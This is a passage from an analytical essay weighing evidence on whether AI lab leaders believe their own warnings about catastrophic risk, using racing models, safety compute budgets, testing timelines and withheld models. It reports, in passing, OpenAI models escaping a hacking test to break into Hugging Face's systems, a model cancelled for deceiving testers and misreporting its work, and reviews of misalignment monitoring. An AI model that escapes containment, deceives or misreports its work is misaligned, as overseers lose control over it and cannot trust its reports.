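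This matters for interpreting what the leaders said at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei said that he would prefer a slower pace but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Transformer concluded that they were in a prisoner's dilemma. But in a single round of that game, a promise to stop once the others have stopped is worthless, since that is when going ahead pays best. Only in an assurance game would a leader want to keep it. (A leader in a prisoner's dilemma could still sincerely want a treaty that forced everyone to stop, himself included, and Amodei's remark about enforcement fits that too.)

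If Hassabis meant his answer, it sets a lower bound on his private estimate, because he would want to join a general pause only if p were above G / (G + L). His decision to keep building sets an upper bound. With the invented inputs L = 9G, r = 0.9 and q = 0.3, his estimate would lie between 10 and 28 percent. He risked nothing by making the offer, because nobody was in a position to accept it. Still, a conditional offer can provide a lower bound, which building alone can't.

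Amodei's position is harder to classify. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a slower pace, but called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. If everyone stopped, the worry about authoritarian states would disappear, but the benefits would still be lost. So he seems to want everyone to slow down but not to stop, as his remarks to Chang also suggested.

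In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh studied when two competing firms would stop. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. But if news of a stop travels slowly, both may race forever, because a firm that stops falls behind before its rival finds out and follows. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster news can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

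Their second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the top racing speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average rate of disaster if both firms race:

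- below (1 − g)(α − β), joint racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not;
- between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety moving at half speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In this model, an observer can rule out only a high hazard if firms race and only a low one if they pace. Between the cutoffs, the same beliefs support either choice. The firms care only about profit, so pacing would show that they feared a disaster for their business, not that they cared about humanity. Keeping new AI models secret makes pacing harder between the cutoffs, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices.

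People can also misjudge which game they are in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities racing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing doesn't show that winning is good for them.

### The race to the top

Amodei has another argument for building that doesn't rely on displacement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described Anthropic's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety, a "race to the top". His November essay adds that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why.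 Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

In the model's terms, Anthropic is trying to lower q. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So Anthropic's example has to remove more risk from its rivals' work than Anthropic's own work and the extra speed add. In the earlier case, where both companies build and Anthropic's risk is 20 percent and the rival's is 30, Anthropic's example would have to bring the rival's risk down to 12.5 percent to leave the world no worse off, even if nobody sped up.

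Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the "top" in Anthropic's race to the top woefully inadequate, and therefore thinks that running a race to superintelligence in order to run a race on safety is a poor deal. He adds that a company can run the safety race from second place. Conduct can't settle the technical dispute over whether the top is high enough. The point about second place is harder to answer, because Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Amodei would need to show that the extra influence of being first outweighs the acceleration, and a few recruiting stories don't show that. As Mowshowitz notes, those stories may mislead if candidates praise a safety practice mainly to get hired. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, but a leader who only wanted to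 win could make the same argument.

### What rivals can't excuse

Commercial pressure and fear of rivals both push AI companies to race. Mills notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares, need ever better models to justify their valuations. A leader who races for money and one who races to keep worse people from winning will therefore do many of the same things. To tell them apart, an observer has to look for actions that competition doesn't explain.

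A company can take some precautions while giving up little or none of its lead. For example, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access) without waiting for other companies. Refusing such a precaution reveals more about a leader's beliefs than accepting it. Suppose 95 percent of leaders who believe in the danger would accept one, as would 70 percent of those who don't. Believers would then be only about 1.4 times as likely as non-believers to accept it, while non-believers would be six times as likely as believers to refuse it.

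A lab that is clearly ahead also has less excuse for neglecting safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team can take more precautions the larger its lead, so a leader who believes in the danger should give up some of that lead to take them. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because they rarely know how far ahead a lab's unreleased models are.

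Finally, a leader can try to change the rules for everyone, and one who builds AI only because rivals do should want to. In July, Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI, Axios reported. But rules can also protect the companies already ahead, so lobbying for them is better evidence of belief when they would burden the leader's own lab at least as much as its rivals.

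## How much compute and staff the labs give to safety

A lab divides its compute (the processing time of specialized chips) among customers, capability research (work that makes models more powerful) and safety research. It can give safety research more compute without slowing capability research if it takes that compute from the customers' share. The lab then loses revenue, which matters when revenue pays for next year's chips, but it doesn't immediately lose its lead to a rival. Competition is therefore a weaker excuse for a small safety budget than for building AI at all.

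### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined. The company said that such a system could pose an existential risk and admitted that it didn't yet know how to control one. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 it dissolved the team, which then had about 25 members, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that amount. He cited half a dozen people familiar with its work, who all spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares.

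The promise was smaller than it sounds, because "secured to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it acquired later. If the company's compute doubled every year, that amount would be 10 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after four. The schedule is also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the promised compute in the fourth.

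Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026) revisited the pledge in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of the article, the team actually got between 1 and 2 percent, often on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour, so the percentage may overstate how much work the team could do. The slowest of the three schedules would also have given the team 1 to 2 percent in its first year, so OpenAI could have claimed to be on track until it dissolved the team.

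OpenAI's refusals of its Superalignment team's requests for compute are better evidence than the percentage. OpenAI sets its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers can ask for extra between budgets. Kahn's sources said the leadership routinely turned down Superalignment's requests, and that this held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The refusals are therefore evidence mainly about McGrew and Murati, and about Altman only to the extent that he set or approved the policy.

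Office politics may also have contributed to the compute shortage. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Five sources said the shortage got worse from then on, and the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. A shortage caused by office politics wouldn't tell us much about anyone's view of extinction risk. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start, when Sutskever was still in favor.

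OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Altman and Brockman responded publicly to Leike, who had complained that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". They wrote that safety work had to keep growing to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. This could be an honest disagreement about which research works, since a leader who feared superintelligence but thought Superalignment's projects were unpromising might have turned down the same requests for compute.

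He would have had less reason to make the promise, though. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 percent of leaders who took the danger seriously would let such a promise lapse within a year, and 80 percent of those who did not. The likelihood ratio is then one half, and an observer who began at even odds would end up 33 percent confident that the leader took the danger seriously. That is lower, but it is still quite possible that he was worried, backed the wrong team and then changed his mind.

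### Anthropic's 6 percent

OpenAI's figures come from promises and leaks, but Anthropic has published one of its own. On 17 September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development on 13–20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It included compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

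The 6 percent is a share of Anthropic's research compute, which is only part of its total compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers used at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that 73 percent were research, safety would get a little over 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute. If research were half of the total, safety would get 3 percent.

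A figure from a single week can also mislead. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of compute out of 100. If the company starts a training run that adds 50 units, their share drops to 4 percent even though they are doing as much work as before. Anthropic published its figure two months after the week it describes, so it could have picked a flattering week, though 6 percent is low enough that this seems unlikely. Anthropic calls its figures a snapshot and says its planned embedded evaluators will monitor them.

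The definition of safety probably matters more than the choice of week. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a strict rule for disclosures of this kind: any work with some benefit for capability counts as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. Their example is an imaginary lab that puts 64 percent of its compute into capability research, 4 percent into other research and 4 percent into classifiers, which are programs that detect misuse by customers. If the other research is all safety work, this lab could truthfully report that safety takes 4 percent of its compute, 6 percent of its research compute, or 8 percent of its compute with the classifiers included.

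In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the boundary between capability and safety research is fuzzy, and would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as safety. A company that wants to look careful has the opposite incentive. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants outside auditors to check the figures. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent when a company is trying hard to get round the rules. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could still be larger than Anthropic's whole safety budget.

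Counting people or papers is also difficult. OpenAI had safety staff outside the 25-member Superalignment team, since Kahn also mentions safety researchers who left other teams. The share of a lab's papers that deal with safety depends on what the lab chooses to publish. If it keeps its capability results secret for commercial reasons, that share rises even if it does no more safety research.

The 6 percent figure is ambiguous evidence about Amodei's sincerity. It looks small beside his stated 25 percent, which counts slightly against him. Its publication counts slightly in his favor, because a company that used safety only as a sales pitch would have had little reason to publish such a low number and would more likely have described only its safety research.

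### Monitoring costs

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its riskiest work that adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers. This figure is separate from the 20 percent in its 2023 pledge. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The announcement, which also covered a pause in some training, followed a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a controlled hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

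The 20 percent applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that work used a tenth of the company's compute, the overhead would be 2 percent of the total. Monitoring makes current work safer only while it continues, whereas research, if it succeeds, produces knowledge that lowers the risk from every later model. A lab could therefore spend heavily on monitoring and still have no idea how to control a superintelligence.

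OpenAI's monitoring is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than a speech, because it is a real expense. It is good evidence that they worry about incidents like the July break-in. It is weak evidence that they worry about human extinction, because a leader who thought extinction impossible would still want to avoid another break-in and the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow.

### What a stated risk would justify

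Whether 6 percent is low depends on what a sensible person with the same fears would spend. Jones, who calculated how much extinction risk is worth accepting, addresses this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In his model, a society can consume its income or spend some of it on lowering the risk, and it should keep adding to that spending until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of extra survival.

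US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

The 5 percent figure assumes that the spending would reduce the risk. In most versions of the full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if people place no value on future generations. Some assumptions give much higher figures. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, a post in an investment newsletter, quotes results from Jones's paper of 5.9 percent of GDP if the spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if people also value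 their descendants. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari (2023) praised an early version of the paper as bold and noted the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs.

US GDP is around $30 trillion, so 1 percent is about $300 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the $1.4 trillion a year implied by the Goldman Sachs forecast of AI spending. The comparison is crude, because the forecast isn't limited to the United States and Jones is asking what a whole society should pay. A company that causes a catastrophe bears only a small part of the harm, so it has reason to spend less than society would want, as with pollution.

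The method works less well at the risk figures AI leaders give. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 10 percent risk of death is worth $1 million per person, which is more than most people will ever own. At that point, the limit on spending becomes how much risk the money can remove, rather than how much people are willing to pay.

### How much extra compute might buy

Gan's model gives one answer. A lab spends 18 months going from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. It starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent with customers. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. Some of the danger accumulates with every month the lab spends at a given level of capability, and some comes with each advance, however slowly the lab makes it. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which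 multiplies all later danger by

e^(−S).

Adding about 0.69 to S therefore halves the danger from then on. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H).

Knowledge can only reduce danger that is still to come, so it does the most good early.

Gan then lets the lab take compute from customers until they have lost 11.5 percent of their service over the 18 months. At a constant rate, this raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent, which Gan's results imply would reduce a 25 percent risk to about 16 percent. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and lowers that share to 5 percent by the time the lab is halfway to its final capability. It reduces the same risk to 14 percent without delaying any model.

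An 11-point drop would easily justify a bigger safety budget, but a good part of it comes from Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is. Gan adapted a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 25 to 10 percent. Gan says the results show what such judgments imply and are not estimates. A leader who thinks a year of safety work would achieve much less can accept the model's equations and still see little point in a bigger budget.

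Gan finds that when a lab already puts more than about 64 percent of its compute into research, it loses less by taking safety compute from capability research than by cutting service to customers. Anthropic may be above that line, although its 73 percent includes free users and internal use. In the model's baseline, each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, so moving ten points would delay it by roughly a month. A lab could stay ahead despite that delay if its nearest rival needed a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project supposes, but not if the rival were two weeks behind.

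### From a budget to an implied value

A safety budget can be turned into an implied price for preventing catastrophe. Take a lab that spends $20 billion on compute over the period. Moving one more percent of it into safety costs $200 million. In the constant-rate version of Gan's model, each extra point of safety share lowers a 25 percent risk by a little under one percentage point on average, which the first row of the table rounds up to one. If the leader refuses to move the money, he is acting as if preventing a certain catastrophe were worth less than

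$200 million / 0.01 = $20 billion.

That is $2.50 for each of the 8 billion people alive. The other rows show what the same refusal implies if the extra spending achieves far less.

| Risk removed by $200 million | Implied value of preventing catastrophe | Per person alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | Under $20 billion | Under $2.50 |
| 0.01 percentage points | Under $2 trillion | Under $250 |
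| 0.0001 percentage points (one in a million) | Under $200 trillion | Under $25,000 |

Even in the last row, where safety research is ten thousand times less effective than Gan assumes, the implied value of a life is a tiny fraction of the $10 million that US policymakers use. A leader who valued every life at close to that would refuse to give safety more compute only if he thought it would be practically useless or harmful.

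Suppose a leader privately thinks the risk is 0.1 percent, not 25 percent, and that the same $200 million would still remove one twenty-fifth of it. His refusal to spend the money implies a value of under $625 per person. A leader who weighs everyone's life this way should want a bigger safety budget whether he thinks the risk is large or small, so a small budget doesn't show which he believes.

For a leader who cares only about his company, the level of risk he believes in does affect whether safety spending is worthwhile. If the company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would wipe it out, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $10 billion to him, and he should be willing to pay $200 million for it. If he thinks the whole risk is 0.1 percent, the same money protects only $40 million of the company's value, and he should refuse. A low budget is therefore better evidence of disbelief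 in a selfish leader than in an unselfish one. But outsiders seldom know which kind of leader they are observing. A selfish leader who believed the risk was high would also refuse if he thought the money would remove only 0.01 percentage points of it.

### Too few good projects, or the wrong kind

The labs can reply that safety research can't absorb much more compute, because good ideas and good researchers may be scarcer than chips. Gan partly allows for this by assuming that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since people learn a lot from studying the models they already run. Under that assumption, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If nine tenths of the learning needed no dedicated compute, doubling the share would speed it up by 4 percent.

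A shortage of researchers and good projects probably explains part of the low share, but it doesn't fit the one case with public details. OpenAI's Superalignment team had projects and asked for compute, and the company's leadership said no. The shortage may also be becoming a weaker excuse. AI-driven work already took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the July week, according to EconoTimes, and if AI systems can do useful safety research, a lab can use compute to make up for missing researchers. A worried leader who couldn't find enough good projects could also pay outsiders to come up with some. That money wouldn't show up in a compute share, which is another reason not to judge him by the 6 percent alone.

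Safety research may also make AI more powerful. Work that gets a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. In Gan's model this is a reason to do more safety research, because a lab that gets some capability out of it suffers less delay and its customers lose less. A leader who thinks speed itself is the main danger could conclude the opposite and keep his safety budget small out of fear, since a discovery that makes models slightly safer and much more capable might leave the world worse off.

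Safety research that also improves the product reveals little about a leader's beliefs, because a leader who didn't fear extinction would fund it too. Research that no customer would pay for reveals more, and OpenAI's Superalignment team came close to doing that kind, since it was preparing for systems that didn't exist yet. After the team ended, Altman and Brockman described an approach that concentrates on models OpenAI is developing now. They may well be right that people learn more from testing real systems, but a company whose leaders didn't fear superintelligence would also have had good reason to make this change.

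## Testing cut short, and models held back

The time OpenAI spends testing its models is a fair check on the test-based approach that Altman and Brockman defended in May 2024. That month, OpenAI launched GPT-4o after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks.

Before launching a model, a lab tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users. Each week of testing delays sales and gives a rival more time to launch first.

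### From six months to a few days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post described the much shorter testing of GPT-4o in an article that the Sun Journal also carried. Three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told the Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. They also said that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners, Windows Central reported.

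The fixed launch date is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed than the more memorable party, which the company could easily have cancelled. Leaders who saw a real chance of failure would have left time to deal with it, so OpenAI's leaders apparently expected GPT-4o to pass. They may have had good reason to, since they had already sold GPT-4 for a year without a catastrophe.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days, in some cases less than a week, to test o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI had earlier committed to tests in which specialists train a copy of the model further on a subject such as biology to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. These tests require custom data and outside experts, and the Financial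 Times found that OpenAI had done them only with older, weaker models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of models instead of the ones it released.

OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were almost identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can speed up some tests. OpenAI's system card for o3 (its published account of the model's tests) includes scores for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers, and for accuracy on four thousand factual questions. Computers can run both kinds of test very quickly. Automation helps much less with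 tests that need new data and human experts, which a leader worried about bioweapons would care about most.

The anonymous testers may not have seen everything either. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", so that even staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but didn't publish the model card, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental and said it had tested the model. Because the card was late, outsiders couldn't check those tests when the public began using the model, but the delay doesn't show that the tests themselves were late or short.

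Some outside testers still had little time in 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a "minimal set" of 38 hard software tasks before its June launch, and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks alone. For Mythos 5.1, released around the start of September, METR had ten business days of access, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. The ten days cover one outside group's preliminary look at how well the model could do AI research, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4's six months. The labs' own testing may have lasted much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests by two outside groups, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and covers whether the model fakes good behavior or evades monitoring.

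### Launches that tests delayed or stopped

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model due out within days, might help people make bioweapons. Anthropic was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek described the company's response that May. Staff who test models for dangerous abilities were at a conference in Santa Cruz, where they shut themselves in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei, joining by video, told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." The tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, and Amodei called the delay "painful".

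Amodei's staff had offered him a way to keep to the schedule and still say that Anthropic had run the tests. A leader who only wanted to look careful would probably have taken it. However, the quotations come from Amodei himself, and the delay was short. A written warning about bioweapons from his safety team also gives a chief executive legal reasons to wait, whatever he thinks about human extinction.

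Anthropic's next major model, Claude Opus 4, did seem more dangerous. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that it was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons, and that the company launched it in May 2025 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic had to do extra work but did not have to withhold the model.

Amodei says that Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when it held back an early version of Claude for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But he is judging the cost in hindsight. Nobody in 2022 knew how popular chatbots would become, so the sacrifice would have looked smaller to him at the time.

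OpenAI's clearest case of holding back a model came in 2026. In August it delayed its Astra model while it strengthened security, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month, shortly before its developer conference, it canceled the October launch of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the new model was more deceptive in tests than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes misreported its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model also fell short on staying within the limits of its task.

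So OpenAI's tests can stop a launch. People who worry about losing control of AI worry about exactly these faults, but customers also dislike them, since they don't want an assistant that lies about what it has done. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. Like the company's spending on monitoring, the cancellation is better evidence that its leaders worry about misbehaving models than that they fear extinction.

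### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic gave up more by holding back Mythos. By early 2026 it had a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. From April it gave a preview to about 150 selected organizations so they could repair their own systems, and these users reported more than 10,000 critical flaws, according to TechSpot. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with filters on dangerous subjects. It kept the less restricted version, Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

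For about two months, Anthropic declined to sell its best model to most of its customers, giving safety as its reason. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management there, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its guardrails. Amodei has since cited the delay as a costly act, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

Anthropic may have held the general release until June, rather than April, because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that the June models cost about half as much to use as the preview had, and twice as much as the company's previous flagship. The preview was therefore about four times as expensive as the old flagship, which suggests that it was costly to run. The later price cut suggests that Anthropic had found more capacity or made the model more efficient.

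A shortage of chips doesn't explain who got access. A company short of chips can raise the price until demand falls, but Anthropic chose customers who defend computer systems. A shortage also doesn't explain why access to Mythos 5 is still more restricted than access to Fable 5. They are the same model apart from the safeguards, so running either should take about the same computing power.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when the company advertised how convincingly the model wrote while withholding it as too dangerous. People later welcomed much stronger models. Holding back Mythos brought Anthropic attention, but if that had been the only purpose, the company could have dropped the restrictions once the news spread. Instead it gave Fable 5 filters that refuse requests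 about security, biology and chemistry, which must annoy some paying customers. The 10,000 reported flaws also suggest that the danger was real.

But some of Fable 5's filters protect Anthropic from competitors, so they aren't sacrifices. The model refuses requests that would help with distillation (training another model on its answers) and gives worse answers to people trying to build advanced AI. These limits may also slow dangerous research elsewhere.

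The third possibility is government pressure, but the known dispute came after the June release. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the government had warned Anthropic about a jailbreak of Fable 5 and that Amodei had refused to fix it. Anthropic said the jailbreak wasn't serious, but it rolled back access to both models after the government intervened. Officials could also have pressured the company privately in the spring. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) thinks that legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of the decisions that Amodei cites.

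These explanations make withholding the model weaker evidence than in the earlier invented example, where the likelihood ratio was 6. Suppose that, when chips are scarce and withholding a model brings publicity, 35 percent of believers and 15 percent of other leaders would withhold it. The ratio is then about 2.3, and an observer who started at even odds would become 70 percent confident that the leader is a believer. That is still a substantial change, and it would be larger for the filters and the choice of customers, which the chip shortage doesn't explain.

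But this belief is mostly about misuse. Keeping Mythos from the public protects people from hackers. It offers much less protection from a model that pursues its own goals, because Anthropic can still use the model internally. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use.

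The same report covers an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers several possible reasons for holding it back. A lab might withhold a model because it is unfinished, too expensive to serve, or more valuable as a private advantage, so withholding one isn't necessarily a sign of caution.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report rates the risk of catastrophe from its models as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that its filters for chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody there noticed for eleven months.

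On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

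METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which might have kept the criticism from becoming public, but it let METR publish without redactions or changes to its conclusions. A leader who wanted only an endorsement would have been less likely to do that, although a review that agrees the risk is low also helps a company preparing to sell shares.

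In May, METR said that the section on automated AI research in the previous report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned to revise the section. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, this time with much greater access to private data. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

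### Harmless now, dangerous later

Amodei puts the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent, while his company rates the risk from its current models as low. These estimates are consistent if he thinks nearly all the danger comes from more powerful models that don't exist yet. Under Anthropic's original safety framework, as Bloomberg Businessweek described it, the company could carry on with "business as usual" as long as its models stayed below a set level of danger.

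Short testing reveals little about a leader's fears if he expects the danger to come from later models. Suppose he puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent but thinks the model he is about to release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. Even perfect testing could remove only that one-in-a-million risk, and during the months it took, he might lose a lead that he hopes to use later, when caution matters more.

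More invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose 90 percent of leaders who don't believe in the danger would cut testing to a few days, as would 80 percent of believers who think current models are harmless, but only 20 percent of believers who think they are already dangerous. If nine believers in ten think the danger lies in the future, 74 percent of all believers would cut the tests. The likelihood ratio is about 0.82, and an observer who started at even odds would still be 45 percent confident that the leader believed his warnings. If only half of believers thought current models were harmless, 50 percent of all believers would cut the tests, and the observer's confidence would fall to 36 percent.

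A leader who reasons this way still has to know when the harmless period ends, and testing is one of the main ways to find out. He can partly rely on trends, as METR did when it judged that Mythos 5 was a roughly normal step up from earlier models. But if danger grows with capability, he should want more thorough tests for each new generation. OpenAI cut its testing time from six months to days as its models improved, and better automation explains only part of the reduction.

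The excuse was also stronger in 2024 than it is now. GPT-4o was an improved chatbot, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic's models had also reached the top of the scale on its best tests of automated research, so those tests were no longer informative. A leader who gave a new model only a few days of testing would now need some other reason to think it harmless, and METR's main reason, the models' limited capabilities, becomes weaker with each new release.

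## Positions on liability and binding rules

When Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to finish its tests, its rivals could keep selling their models. A law requiring every lab to run the same tests would have delayed Anthropic by the same few days without helping anyone overtake it. Leaders who say competition forces them to take risks should therefore welcome such a law, or at least explain what is wrong with it.

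A California statute covers the main US companies, because they all do business there, but no American law can stop a Chinese lab from training a model in China. An executive who mostly fears China can therefore object that strict rules would slow only US companies. That objection has some merit against a law that lets officials block models, but very little against one that makes companies publish their safety plans.

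### Making companies pay

The law already discourages dangerous conduct in general by making people pay for the harm they cause. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. One well-known test, from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, treats a company as careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

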